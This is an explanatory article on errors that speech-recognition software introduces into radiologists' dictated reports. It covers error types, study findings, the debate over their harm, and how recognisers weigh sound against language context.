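# Speech-recognition errors in dictated radiology reports

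## How radiology reports are dictated and what can go wrong in the text

Speech-recognition errors in radiology reports are mistakes made when software transcribes the speech of a radiologist, a doctor who interprets X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound and other medical images. Most radiologists now dictate their reports to such software, then read, correct and sign the text. The software sometimes writes the wrong word because it sounds like the one spoken, drops a short word such as "no", or produces a meaningless phrase. Radiologists miss some of these mistakes, which then remain in the final, signed report that the treating doctors see. Doctors and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some consider the errors a serious hazard, some accept them in exchange for faster reports, and others think better software is removing them.

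### What the report is for

A radiology report usually has a "findings" section, which describes the images, and an "impression", which gives the radiologist's conclusion. The report is a legal document. Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, says it commits the radiologist to an official interpretation of a single examination.

The referrer, the doctor who asked for the scan, normally acts on the report and decides on surgery, drugs, another scan or nothing. Hospital specialists can look at the images themselves and question the radiologist at meetings. Family doctors usually can't do either, so they depend more on the report's wording. Brady notes that even inside hospitals, referrers and radiologists talk less than they did when a doctor in a hurry had to walk to the radiology department to see the films. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, in the vast majority of cases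 the written report is the radiologist's only opportunity to tell the referrer what the scan showed.

Patients read the reports too. Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026) cites research in which patients viewed nearly half of reports before the ordering doctor did. A patient is much less likely than a doctor to recognise a wrong word as an error.

### From speech to signed report

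For most of the history of radiology, the radiologist spoke into a recorder and a transcriptionist, trained in medical dictation, typed up the recording. The radiologist then checked the typed page and signed it. The process often took days, but it meant that a second person worked on each report, and transcriptionists came to know each radiologist's cadences and stock expressions. In *Speech Recognition Technology Shows Promise for Better Radiology Reports*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Philadelphia neuroradiologist Adam Flanders recalls that good transcriptionists would spot errors and omissions, flag the report and send it back. Transcriptionists also made mistakes. Brady cites a study in which 33.8% of transcribed reports needed editing by the radiologist before approval, and in 5.6% the changes were significant for the patient.

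Self-editing has largely replaced that arrangement. Working alone, the radiologist dictates into a microphone while looking at the images, and the recogniser (the speech-recognition system in use) puts text on the screen. The radiologist reads it, corrects it by voice or keyboard, and signs. Reports now reach the referrer in hours or minutes, and the department saves the cost of typing. The radiologist's editing time offsets part of that saving. Brady cites estimates that editing adds 20 to 30% to the time needed to interpret and dictate a study. For an error to reach the signed report, two things have to go wrong. *Voice Recognition System Report Accuracy*, an audit guide from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, lists them as the software failing to identify a word and the user failing to spot the mistake.

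Teaching hospitals add another reader. *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* (Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues, 2020) describes the process at University Hospital Basel. A trainee dictates a "written" report, reviews the case with a senior colleague, and sends a corrected "preliminary" report to a staff radiologist, whose signature makes it "approved". Senior staff who dictate their own reports can sign them immediately, without anyone else reading the text.

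In a third, hybrid workflow, the recogniser produces the draft, a transcriptionist corrects it and the doctor signs it. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* calls this by its industry name, "back-end" speech recognition. Nuance, which makes the widely used PowerScribe recogniser, still recommended it for some customers in 2009. In *Radiologists underestimate overlooked SR report errors*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, a Nuance product manager advised radiologists whose recognition rate reached 95% to edit their own reports, and those below that rate to have a transcriptionist correct them.

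### How self-editing took over

Radiologists first used speech recognition in 1981, according to *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports* (du Toit, Hattingh and Pitcher, 2015). The early systems required a pause between words and saved no time. Programs that recognised continuous speech arrived in 1994, and by 1999 the best were claimed to be 99% accurate. Everyday use began in the early 2000s, according to *Write First Time* (Pool, Chang and Siemienowicz, 2021). The spread of digital image archives seems to have mattered as much as better recognition, since the Royal College of Radiologists notes that few departments used the software until those archives became widespread.

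Tygerberg Hospital in Cape Town, where du Toit and colleagues worked, had only two transcriptionists for 34 radiologists and trainees, who performed more than 160,000 examinations a year. The hospital installed a Philips speech recogniser in January 2010 and let its doctors choose between it and typed dictation. When the researchers collected a second batch of reports four years later, typed dictation was no longer in routine use. RSNA now describes speech recognition as nearly universally accepted.

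A newer method generates report text from the image, without dictation. In June 2026 the company Aidoc announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had granted its First Read software a Breakthrough Device Designation, which speeds regulatory review but is not approval. The software analyses chest X-rays and generates preliminary report text, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Text generated this way can also contain errors, but they do not come from speech recognition.

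### Kinds of error in the text

A sound-alike substitution replaces the spoken word with one that sounds similar. In the Tygerberg reports, du Toit and colleagues found "speculation" for "spiculation", the spiky outline that makes a mass look malignant, and "severe carcinoma" for "liver carcinoma". Recognisers select words partly by sound and partly by which words usually go together, so they can easily produce a near-homophone of the word spoken.

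An omission leaves out a word that the radiologist spoke. One Tygerberg sentence ended before the diagnosis: "Calcified haematoma in the right frontal lobe consistent with". The most serious common omission is the word "no". If it is missing from "no intracranial haemorrhage", the report describes bleeding inside the skull of a patient who has none.

An insertion adds a word that does not belong. Pool and colleagues quote a report on "the left right finger", which looks like an insertion. Nobody can be sure without the recording, because the radiologist may have said "left" and then corrected it to "right", and both words may have been transcribed accurately.

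Substitution, omission and insertion describe what happened to the words, but a doctor reading the report does not know what the radiologist said, so what matters to that doctor is whether the text looks wrong. Any reader would notice a nonsense error such as "anterior and posterior in the osseous artery", from Tygerberg, even without being able to work out what the radiologist meant. A plausible error, which Pool and colleagues call a "missense" error, reads as normal radiology. The same software mistake can produce either kind. "Into plate sclerosis" for "end-plate sclerosis" is visibly wrong, but "bile" for "bowel" may go unnoticed, and du Toit and colleagues point out that doctors would investigate disease in the two places quite differently. The German words "eine" ("a" or "one") and "keine" ("no" or "none") are an especially risky pair because they differ by only one consonant, and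 confusing them can change a report from stating that a finding is present to stating that it is absent, or the reverse.

Researchers disagree on whether nonsense phrases are worse than errors that read plausibly. Chang, Strahan and Jolley's audit of reports from Melbourne, *Non-Clinical Errors Using Voice Recognition Dictation Software for Radiology Reports*, classed nonsense phrases as "very significant" because the meaning is lost. *Write First Time*, which Chian Chang also co-wrote, lists complete nonsense among the mistakes that seldom cause major problems, because the reader can see them, and treats omissions and plausible errors as the greater concern.

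Counts of the errors by kind do not all put the same one first. In a review of 378 reports that Brady cites, spelling and grammar mistakes were the most common. Wrong words led in three other studies:

- In the Melbourne audit, AuntMinnie's *Audit of radiology report errors stimulates change* gives 38% substitutions, 28% insertions and 14% deletions.
- Leslie Quint's study at the University of Michigan, which AuntMinnie covered, found 96 significant errors, among them 31 wrong words, 19 nonsense phrases and 16 missing words.
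- In Toronto, Sarah Basma's group counted 85 major errors in breast-imaging reports made with speech recognition. AuntMinnieEurope's *Speech recognition produces errors in breast reports* lists 22 substitutions, 18 added words, 10 omissions and 6 nonsense phrases, with only 2 cases of a missing or added "no".

All three studies looked at finished reports, so the figures cover errors that radiologists failed to catch and may not match what the recogniser first produced. The low count for "no" may also be an underestimate, because a sentence that has lost its "no" usually looks correct to a reviewer who has only the text.

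### Mistakes that do not come from the recogniser

A radiologist can overlook a tumour (a perceptual error) or see it and mistake it for a harmless cyst (a cognitive error). The recogniser may then transcribe the wrong conclusion accurately. David Yousem of Johns Hopkins, speaking to RSNA, considered perceptual and cognitive errors a much more likely source of mistakes than the format of the report. The text errors described above arise after the radiologist has interpreted the images, which is why the Melbourne audit labels them "non-clinical".

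Some errors in reports made with speech recognition come from typing, so a count of errors in these reports includes some that the software did not make. At the Mayo Clinic, Ringler, Goss and Bartholmai, in *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Radiology Reports Associated With Speech Recognition Software*, had transcriptionists proofread signed reports that radiologists had edited themselves. In 16,767 reports the worst error was minor, and in 10,151 of those it was a spelling mistake. Speech recognition software seldom misspells because it draws on a stored vocabulary, and Ringler and colleagues took the figure as a sign that many radiologists prefer typing to dictating.

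Speakers also say things they do not mean. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) measured this outside medicine by comparing 106 scripted messages with recordings of one person reading them aloud. The reader departed from the script in 85 of the messages, by 453 words out of 10,776 (4.2%). Many of the departures were repeated words or spoken self-corrections. A recogniser that made no errors would still have transcribed all these departures. Radiologists have no script and compose their sentences while studying a scan.

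The slip that causes most concern in radiology is saying "left" for "right". Vosshenrich and colleagues compared trainees' preliminary reports with the approved versions for 78,625 examinations in Basel. Staff radiologists changed four words more than any others, the German for "right", "left", "one" and "none", each about once in every 9 to 14 reports. The researchers attributed the "one" and "none" changes to the recogniser, and the "left" and "right" changes to confusion by the radiologist. They inferred this from text alone, but the sounds of the words support it, since "eine" and "keine" rhyme, while "links" (left) and "rechts" (right) are hard to mishear for each other. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a scoping review of medical speech recognition, nevertheless lists left/right confusions among the recognisers' most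 common mistakes in radiology. That looks like a misattribution, and it matters in practice because a more accurate recogniser would more reliably transcribe the wrong side when the radiologist says it.

### Word error rate

Engineers judge a recogniser by its word error rate. They start from a correct transcript and line up the recogniser's text against it, word by word, in the way that needs the fewest edits. They then count the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D), which are the omissions described above, and the inserted words (I), and divide the total by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

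Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Mansoor and colleagues note that the error rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. Vendors tend to quote accuracy instead, which is roughly 100% minus the error rate. Brady points out that 98% accuracy still leaves ten errors in a 500-word report, a plausible length for a CT or MRI report.

Suppose a radiologist says "small left pleural effusion no pneumothorax" and the recogniser returns "small left pleural infusion pneumothorax". Lined up, the two versions look like this:

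| Spoken | small | left | pleural | effusion | no | pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | small | left | pleural | infusion | (missing) | pneumothorax |
| Error | | | | substitution | deletion | |

There is one substitution, one deletion and no insertion in six spoken words, so the word error rate is 2/6, or 33%.

The two errors would have very different effects on a reader. A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, and a doctor who reads "pleural infusion" will probably guess what the radiologist meant because the phrase is odd. The missing "no" leaves nothing odd in the text, but the report now describes a pneumothorax in a patient who does not have one. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung and may need a drain. Correcting either error alone lowers the word error rate to 1/6, about 17%, but a report still missing the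 "no" could lead to an unnecessary chest drain, while one that still says "infusion" would at worst puzzle the doctor.

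## Three views of how much these errors matter

Everyone agrees that it is dangerous when the software drops the word "no" from a report. They disagree about how often such a mistake gets past the radiologist and misleads a treating doctor, how much delay and expense hospitals should accept to prevent it, and whether better software will soon solve the problem.

### The errors as an overlooked hazard

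During a question session at RSNA's 2012 meeting, Michael McNamara Jr., a radiologist at Case Western Reserve University, called speech-recognition errors a "sleeping giant of a problem". He estimated that his own reports average seven errors each, even though he tries to be careful, according to AuntMinnie's *Errors in reports are a 'sleeping giant of a problem'*. The figure does not come from an audit, and he said the errors range from punctuation to the ludicrous. He called the software "a very dangerous weapon" and singled out errors that add or omit the word "no".

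A single wrong key word can have consequences for the patient, as David Yousem told RSNA, so the argument doesn't depend on a high error count. Besides the lost "no", RSNA's examples include "hyper" for "hypo", "increase" for "decrease" and "cm" for "mm". Each of these errors changes only a few letters and can leave a sentence that looks normal.

McNamara was responding to *Voice Recognition vs Transcriptionist for Radiology Reporting* (Momenin, Abdollahi Mofakham and colleagues, 2012), which compared four sets of 100 chest X-ray reports from five radiologists. When transcriptionists corrected the recogniser's drafts, the error rate was slightly lower than with typed dictation. When the radiologists edited alone, it was 2.5 times higher, and after two years it had risen to 1.5 times its early self-editing level. Speech recognition was in use both before and after the first rise, so the most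 likely cause of that rise is the loss of the transcriptionist.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, also wants a second person to check the text. Its *Speech recognition technology translates to patient risk* (2015, updated 2022) warns that the technology has put patients at risk of injury and death. The Commission prefers a third-party editor to a doctor who corrects the text alone, because doctors often don't review it carefully. In its main example, a patient died after a discharge summary, not a radiology report, gave her insulin dose as 80 units instead of 8. The case supports the warning better than it supports using an editor, because the hospital had already sent the summary abroad for editing.

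The Commission also quotes a disclaimer from a medical record, which warns readers that some words may be wrong and asks them to spot the substitutions from context. This leaves the proofreading to the treating doctor, who might catch an error that makes no sense but can't use context to detect a plausible one.

Radiologists are also poor judges of their own text. Catherine Mandel, an Australian MRI radiologist, says in AuntMinnieEurope's *Voice recognition* that radiologists tend to read what they said rather than what the software wrote. She says that a missing "no" or "not" "could be catastrophic", so she would accept a slower system if it were more accurate. Du Toit and colleagues cite a survey in which most radiologists in one department estimated their own report error rate at below 10%, but the department's actual rate was 22%.

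Hospitals have had little reason to correct that impression. Brady observes that turnaround time, the wait for a finished report, has become a measure of a department's quality, often with no regard to how good the reports are. Du Toit and colleagues add that more thorough editing would use up the savings that led hospitals to buy the software. A department that tracks turnaround time every month but never audits its reports would see how much time speech recognition saves and miss most of the errors it introduces.

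### The errors as a tolerable price

Neelam Dugar, a radiologist at Doncaster and Bassetlaw hospitals in England and an adviser to the Royal College of Radiologists, describes a department that is content with speech recognition. It adopted the technology in 2013, and 90% of its radiologists switched within a week. A CT report is now often ready within 30 minutes of an emergency scan request. Radiologists used to give weekend results orally because there were no secretaries to type them, but now they can issue written reports.

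Dugar told AuntMinnieEurope that very few mistakes had drastically changed the meaning of a report. In the most notable, "20 mm" became "20 cm", and the treating doctor spotted it immediately. She agrees that fresh eyes are needed, but considers proofreading by secretaries unrealistic because of its "huge cost". Proofreading could also delay reports by up to two days. Her evidence has a weakness, though, because it covers only errors that somebody noticed. A wrong side or a missing "no" is harder to spot than a 20 cm measurement and might never be noticed.

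Sampled reports give this view firmer support. Only three of the 200 self-edited reports that Momenin and colleagues examined contained major errors, and the researchers thought most of the errors were unlikely to change a patient's treatment. John Floyd, a partner in a private practice in Iowa, went further, arguing that speech recognition was no less accurate than typing. According to Health Imaging's *Speech recognition demonstrates fewer errors than transcribed reports*, 0.6% of his practice's speech-recognition reports had errors serious enough to need a written correction, compared with 2% of the typed ones.

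Yousem insists on careful proofreading, but his view that misread images are a more likely source of mistakes also supports this side. Resources for preventing errors are limited, and a department might protect more patients by having a second radiologist review difficult scans than by having a typist check every report.

### Whether reports really became faster

Defenders of speech recognition say that fast reporting is part of patient care. In *Voice recognition is here comma like it or not period*, Fox, Aschkenasi and Kalyanpur (2013) point out that emergency departments need results before they can treat or discharge people, and that injured patients can transfer to a trauma centre with their reports already written.

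Several departments compared report turnaround before and after installing the software. Yee's *Speech recognition improves report turnaround time* describes Luciano Prevedello and colleagues' study of a community hospital. AuntMinnie's *Individual factors affect gains from speech recognition* covers a university department. *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care* (Johnson, Lapkin and colleagues, 2014) summarises studies from Finland and the US military.

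| Setting | Comparison | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150-bed US community hospital | Five months before and after | Median 24 hours | Median 1 hour | Yee |
| University of North Carolina, 30 radiologists | Nine months before and after | 28 hours | 12.7 hours | AuntMinnie |
| Finnish department, 14 radiologists | 2005 and 2007 | Mean 24.8 hours | Mean 4.7 hours | Johnson and colleagues |
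| US military facility, 26,600 reports | Typed dictation and speech recognition | 89 hours | 19 hours | Johnson and colleagues |
| Iowa private practice, 24 radiologists | Two years before; months four to six after | 4 to 8% of reports within an hour | 82% within an hour | Health Imaging |

All five became much faster. The slowest reports improved too. At the community hospital, 95% of reports were finished within 33 hours, down from 165. It would be hard to argue that speech recognition had no part in effects this large.

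It is less clear how much of the faster turnaround came from speech recognition, because departments often changed other things at the same time. Baystate Medical Center in Massachusetts cut turnaround for routine final reports from 3.6 days to an hour or less, but this was during a 40-month project with several phases, according to AuntMinnie's *ED report turnaround times drop with speech recognition*. In North Carolina, the gain depended on when senior radiologists signed. Those who finalised trainees' reports while looking at the images cut their turnaround by 66%, while those who signed once a day or less often cut it by 24%. Applied Radiology's *Speech recognition* describes radiologists who greatly improved turnaround by installing a digital image archive and moving one person to a later shift, without increasing total working hours.

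The least favorable result for speech recognition comes from Langer's 2002 comparison of more than 40 radiology sites, included in the review by Johnson and colleagues. It showed no visible gain from speech recognition at sites with a digital archive, where report turnaround averaged 13.3 hours with typists and 15.7 with speech recognition. At sites that used film, the averages were 48.2 hours with typists and 15.5 with speech recognition. The times varied widely, so the small differences mean little.

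These studies also do not show that patients did better. The review by Johnson and colleagues covered all of health care, and its 14 studies mainly measured productivity and accuracy. Faster reports very probably help some emergency patients, but this health benefit, like much of the claimed harm, is inferred.

Slow typing is no longer the main cause of delay in the United States. *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports an analysis of 2.9 million outpatient scans under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. The time from scan to interpretation rose by 177% between 2014 and 2024, and almost all of the rise came after 2021, when speech recognition had long been the normal way to report. Faster dictation has not prevented these longer waits, though returning to typists would presumably lengthen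 them further.

### What the speed costs radiologists

Self-editing moves work from the typist to the radiologist. In *Effect of voice recognition on radiologist reporting time* (2008), observers timed five radiologists as they reported 402 plain X-ray studies, some with speech recognition and some with conventional dictation. Speech recognition took 13.4% longer. The difference was barely statistically significant and varied considerably between radiologists. Radiologists who used templates or a headset microphone, had more experience with the software or spoke English as a first language tended to be faster. The researchers found no significant difference for CT, but they timed only two radiologists on 66 scans, too few to rule out a modest difference.

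Radiologists' own estimates of the added time are higher. For *Vocal Discord* (2000), Elsberry interviewed early users at four American hospital groups. Michael Abiri, chairman of radiology at Beth Israel in New York, said that a radiologist who used to dictate 50 cases in half an hour now needed an hour to dictate and correct them. At Shands Hospital in Florida, Christopher Sistrom surveyed his colleagues, who estimated on average that a report took 1.4 times as long as before. Despite the delay, 80% said they would not go back to the old system, which is among the most direct support for the view that the errors are tolerable.

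Their department's interim chair, Walter Drane, doubted that reporting had slowed so much. He asked how his staff could still go home at five o'clock if they were spending 30 to 40% more time on reports. The community hospital in the table likewise found no significant loss of productivity, and Floyd's practice measured stable or rising output per hour. Reporting could still have slowed at these sites if radiologists saved time elsewhere. Abiri thought they did, because fewer doctors telephoned to ask for missing reports. Sistrom worried that radiologists might instead be spending less time looking at the film, which would increase the chance of a misreading. If he was right, the work of preventing text errors can cause radiologists to misread images.

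The financial case also depends on whether radiologists' time is counted. In AuntMinnie's *Voice recognition provides speed cost benefit advantages*, a hospital spent $789,599 on setting up speech recognition, compared with $475,059 a year for its transcription service, and researchers calculated that the system would pay for itself in 20 months. That is the first figure divided by the second, so it leaves out the hours radiologists spend on corrections. Fox and colleagues cite an estimate that this time is worth about $80,000 per radiologist per year. At that rate, corrections by six radiologists would cost as much as the hospital's whole transcription service. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different places, but it shows that correction time could easily cancel out the saving.

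A department may be able to have both speed and a second reader. In *Introducing Speech Recognition Technology without Disrupting Radiologist Efficiency*, Crane, Branstetter and colleagues had transcriptionists proofread the recogniser's drafts, which they did three times faster than they could type reports. Radiologists became more efficient because they had fewer errors to correct, and turnaround time still dropped dramatically. Fox and colleagues defend speech recognition largely for its speed, but they keep human editors in their own international practice. Tygerberg Hospital had too few transcriptionists to proofread drafts. Du Toit and colleagues conclude that in hospitals like theirs, the question is how to use speech recognition safely rather than whether to use it.

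### The errors as a passing technical fault

The third view is that both sides are arguing over software that is going out of date. Dr. Agarwal, a Nuance executive, wrote in Diagnostic Imaging's *A Closer Look at AI-Powered Voice Recognition in Radiology* (2022) that current recognisers had "far surpassed" those of a few years earlier. Older programs learned from one user reading a set text aloud, whereas newer ones learn from enormous collections of recorded speech and use context to predict the next words. Microsoft's *University of Rochester Medical Center improves the radiology experience with PowerScribe One* (2026) likewise advertises cloud-based speech recognition for more accurate dictation.

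Younger companies argue that a recogniser should be built with knowledge of radiology. Rad AI (2025) launched a system that runs several recognisers at once and has them "vote" on the text. Its chief executive, Doktor Gurson, says older tools "simply transcribe words" and leave radiologists to correct basic errors. Rad AI reports that radiologists saw markedly fewer errors in early evaluations, but the announcement gives no error rates. *New Lantern Releases State-of-the-art Radiology Speech Model*, by Haimson of the competitor New Lantern, promises better handling of left and right, dates and medical terms. Haimson describes the old errors as a constant drain on attention and speed, but "not a catastrophic failure". His view is close to that of radiologists who regard them as a tolerable nuisance.

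Dictating less also reduces errors, because the recogniser has fewer words to get wrong. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Rad AI's co-founder Jeff Chang describes software that writes the impression from the radiologist's dictated findings and saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford likes such tools because the doctor starts with a draft instead of a blank page. But if the recogniser drops a "no" from the findings, the software could write a wrong impression too.

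Automated proofreaders would catch what the recogniser still gets wrong. Jae Ho Sohn of the University of California, San Francisco, wants a program that raises a "red flag" before the radiologist signs and requires only a single click. Yifan Peng of Weill Cornell Medicine imagines what RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* calls "a smart proofreader sitting beside the radiologist". *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, a multicentre study, cites evidence that even experienced radiologists who check reports miss up to 10% of subtle but consequential errors. But software can also raise false alarms. When two radiologists checked 200 reports that the models built by Peng's team had flagged, both confirmed the error in only 99. Langlotz already complains that sorting true from false alerts slows radiologists who use AI to detect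 disease on images, and a proofreader with many false alarms would add to that work.

The record of earlier promises is a reason for caution. In 2000, a year after the claims of 99% accuracy, Abiri told Elsberry that the technology could only now produce reports with minimal errors, and that he was looking at software that might exceed 99%. Errors kept appearing in audits for years afterwards. Momenin and colleagues found a rise in errors over two years, which also counts against the idea that a recogniser steadily improves as it learns from its user. In Cape Town the share of reports with errors barely changed in four years, but the hospital had not updated its software in that time, so the result doesn't show whether a newer recogniser would have done better. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* concludes that even the best systems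 still need significant human correction, though it reviews studies of old recognisers as well as recent ones.

### Where the views part

Four questions divide the three camps, and evidence could in principle answer each of them:

- How many errors reach signed reports? If newer recognisers are removing the problem, audits of recent reports should find far fewer errors than audits from around 2010. A better draft might also make radiologists proofread less carefully, and then the signed reports would improve less than the software did.
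- How many of those errors mislead a reader? McNamara's seven errors per report and Dugar's "very few" serious mistakes could both be accurate if nearly all the errors are trivial or obvious. Counting them is not enough, since someone also has to judge what a treating doctor would have understood.
- How many hurt a patient? Dugar's doctor caught the 20 cm error before it could do damage. Nobody can assume the same of an error that reads normally.
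- Do people or software catch the dangerous ones? A check that removes nine errors in ten would be worth little if the tenth were usually the missing "no". Transcriptionists, radiologists and automated proofreaders all need testing on plausible errors in particular.

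## Why recognisers confuse similar words, and how accurate current ones are

A recogniser compares possible sentences rather than identifying words one at a time by their sound. It scores how well each sentence matches the recording and how likely the sentence is regardless of the recording, and either score can lead it to the wrong word.

### From sound to words

The software first cuts the recording into short, overlapping slices. MedASR, a medical dictation model that Google described in May 2026, takes a 25-millisecond slice every 10 milliseconds and measures its energy in 128 frequency bands (Wu, Variani and colleagues, *MedASR*, 2026). Vowels that sound alike produce similar patterns across those bands, though a vowel and a hiss such as "s" produce very different ones. The pattern for a given vowel also changes with the speaker and the surrounding sounds, so a pattern seldom matches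 only one speech sound.

In the classic design, three components turn these measurements into text. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) describes them as an acoustic model, which maps audio to speech sounds; a pronunciation model, which maps speech sounds to written characters; and a language model, which maps those characters to words and longer stretches of text. The acoustic model scores each candidate sound for a slice rather than choosing one, so several readings of the same half-second remain possible until the language model has scored them too.

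Stanford University's *Speech Recognition Introduction*, a set of lecture slides, derives the rule for combining the scores. The recogniser should pick the word sequence W that is most probable given the sound. Bayes' rule rewrites that probability as:

P(W | sound) = P(sound | W) × P(W) / P(sound)

P(sound) is the same for every candidate sentence W because the recording doesn't change, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The decoding rule is therefore that the recogniser chooses the W that maximises P(sound | W) × P(W).

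The first factor, the likelihood, is the probability of this recording if the speaker had said W. The second, the prior, is the probability of W before the recording is considered. No computer can score every possible sentence, so the software usually uses beam search, which builds sentences piece by piece and keeps only a limited number of promising candidates at each step.

### A worked example

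Suppose, using invented numbers, that a radiologist says "pleural effusion" but slurs the first vowel of "effusion", so the sound fits "infusion" better by 3 to 1. A language model trained on everyday text gives "pleural effusion" only twice the probability of "pleural infusion", because both phrases are rare in such text. A recogniser that multiplies these ratios would pick "infusion". A model trained on radiology reports gives "pleural effusion" 1,000 times the probability, so the recogniser would pick "effusion" despite the slurred vowel.

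| Language model | Sound, effusion : infusion | Context, effusion : infusion | Combined | Word written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1 : 3 | 2 : 1 | 2 : 3 | infusion |
| Radiology | 1 : 3 | 1,000 : 1 | 1,000 : 3 | effusion |

Both rows use the same recording and acoustic score. With the general model, "infusion" scores higher than "effusion" by 3 to 2, but with the radiology model, "effusion" scores higher by about 333 to 1.

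This pair of words is an illustration, not a documented error, but recognisers have made similar mistakes. *MultiMed* (2024) reports "long cancer" for "lung cancer" and attributes the error to the similarity of the two vowels. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues tested ten recognisers on dental dictation in *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* (2025). They found "hyper mineralization" for "hypomineralization", which reverses the meaning, and "axillary" (of the armpit) for "maxillary" (of the upper jaw).

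Software with a radiology vocabulary can still confuse similar-sounding words. Clark, Owen and colleagues (2025), in *That Would Have Been Bad*, filmed ten radiologists in Wales dictating to Nuance software trained on radiology terms. The software transcribed "atelectasis", the collapse of part of a lung, as "8 Electricians". The word is routine in chest reports, so a strong radiology language model should have made this error very unlikely.

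Context can help a recogniser make fewer errors. In *Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models for Multilingual Pathology Report Generation*, researchers ran OpenAI's recogniser Whisper on the same 125 recordings with and without a message that gave it context. The message cut the average character error rate, which is the word error rate calculated on letters, from 34.4% to 6.6%.

The same weighting can override a speaker who says something unusual. If the radiologist in the example had meant an infusion into the space around the lung, the radiology model would still have written "effusion" unless the sound favoured "infusion" by more than 1,000 to 1. Harrington and colleagues saw a mild form of this in ordinary conversation, where the recogniser turned "for long time" into "for a long time", and concluded that it sometimes favours a grammatical sentence over the sounds the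 speaker made. AuntMinnieEurope reports a similar problem in radiology, where the Doncaster system tended to insert "the" and "a".

### Where context cannot help

Context only helps if it favours one candidate over the other. On an MRI scan, a tissue can give a weak signal or none, so a radiologist might dictate either "there appears low signal in the tendon" or "there appears no signal in the tendon". If the language model rates them equally likely, the recogniser chooses by sound alone. If a slurred consonant then makes the sound favour the wrong word by 3 to 1, the recogniser puts that word in the report. Training on more radiology reports would not necessarily help, because both sentences can appear in them.

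In one of the Welsh recordings, a radiologist said "markedly" but the finished report had "mildly", and either word can describe an abnormality. In another session, the software dropped the "no" from a statement about lymphadenopathy (abnormal lymph nodes). The radiologist noticed, groaned "That would have been bad, wouldn't it" and put the word back. Both versions would be ordinary in a radiology report, although the one ruling out lymphadenopathy may be more common.

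The word "no" also gives the acoustic model little sound to identify. Speakers shorten small, unstressed words, sometimes to a single vowel. Harrington and colleagues found that such function words made up 55.6% of the words their recogniser left out, though they did not count "no" separately. In the same study, about 30% of all omissions came at hesitations, repetitions or interruptions. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* likewise lists short common words, numbers and abbreviations as frequent sources of error. Errors in numbers are a particular concern in radiology because reports contain many measurements, and *MultiMed* reports that one model transcribed "4 to 5" as "45".

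A recogniser can only use context to tell apart words that sound exactly the same. The Welsh radiologists dictated their punctuation aloud, saying "comma" and "full stop", and the software often confused "colon" the organ with "colon" the punctuation mark.

Confusion between "left" and "right" is harder to explain this way, because the words sound so different. O'Kane and colleagues report a transcript with "upper left canine" where the script had "upper right canine", and class it as a recogniser error. They judged the transcript against the script, so a narrator who misread the script would have produced the same mismatch. If the recogniser was at fault, software causes at least some of the left/right errors that Vosshenrich and colleagues attributed to radiologists.

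The decoding rule also suggests that a better language model should remove nonsense first, because nonsense has a low P(W), and that the remaining errors should mostly read well. When Harrington and colleagues checked their recogniser's substitutions, about half made sense in the sentence. In 26.5% of all substitutions, the wrong words made sense, sounded like the right ones and changed the meaning, which makes them plausible errors.

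### Accent, noise and breathing

An accent affects the first factor in the rule, the acoustic score. When someone pronounces a word in a way that few speakers in the training data do, the word's acoustic score drops and the recogniser may choose a wrong word instead. Harrington and colleagues tested a version of Whisper on 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester with regional accents, some of them from Punjabi-speaking backgrounds. Each man had his own microphone in a quiet room. Errors made up about 10% of the text, and the recogniser got "Bradford" right only 12 times out of 16.

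The best systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking, have an average error rate of about 4.4%. Comparing this with error rates for accented speech exaggerates the effect of accent, because the leaderboard includes speech read aloud, which is easier to recognise. The top system's error rate on spontaneous speech is 5 to 12%, depending on the dataset. O’Kane and colleagues found no effect of accent in clean recordings and a small one with background noise, but they compared only three narrators reading prepared text. Audits of finished radiology reports have produced conflicting results on how much accent matters.

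Background noise makes sounds harder to tell apart, so the recogniser relies more on its language model to choose between words. Pavan Najran, who presented a British audit in 2015, said that accurate dictation needs a high signal-to-noise ratio, meaning speech much louder than the background (AuntMinnieEurope, *CT, MRI account for most speech recognition errors*).

In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how noise affects the meaning of transcripts. They mixed noise at several volumes into 272 recorded consultations between doctors and simulated patients, then ran Whisper Large-v3 on each version. Steady noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic raised the word error rate only from 16.5% to 20.6% at the loudest setting, but the share of consultations in which a negation went wrong, such as "no fever" becoming "fever", doubled from 19.1% to 39.7%. Background speech raised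 the word error rate much more, to 54.7% at its loudest, and increased extra words from 3% to nearly 15% of the words spoken. In one noisy transcript, Whisper added the sentence "I take Metformin", a diabetes drug that the patient never mentioned.

Noise should affect dictation less than this. The Welsh radiologists held the microphone very close to their mouths and switched it on only to speak. But when several colleagues dictate at once in a reading room, their speech is the more troublesome kind of noise.

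Some radiologists leave the microphone on while they study the images. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the Doncaster software then transcribed their breathing as words. A recogniser scores possible words against background sounds as well as speech, and sometimes a word scores well enough to appear in the text.

### End-to-end models and their own failures

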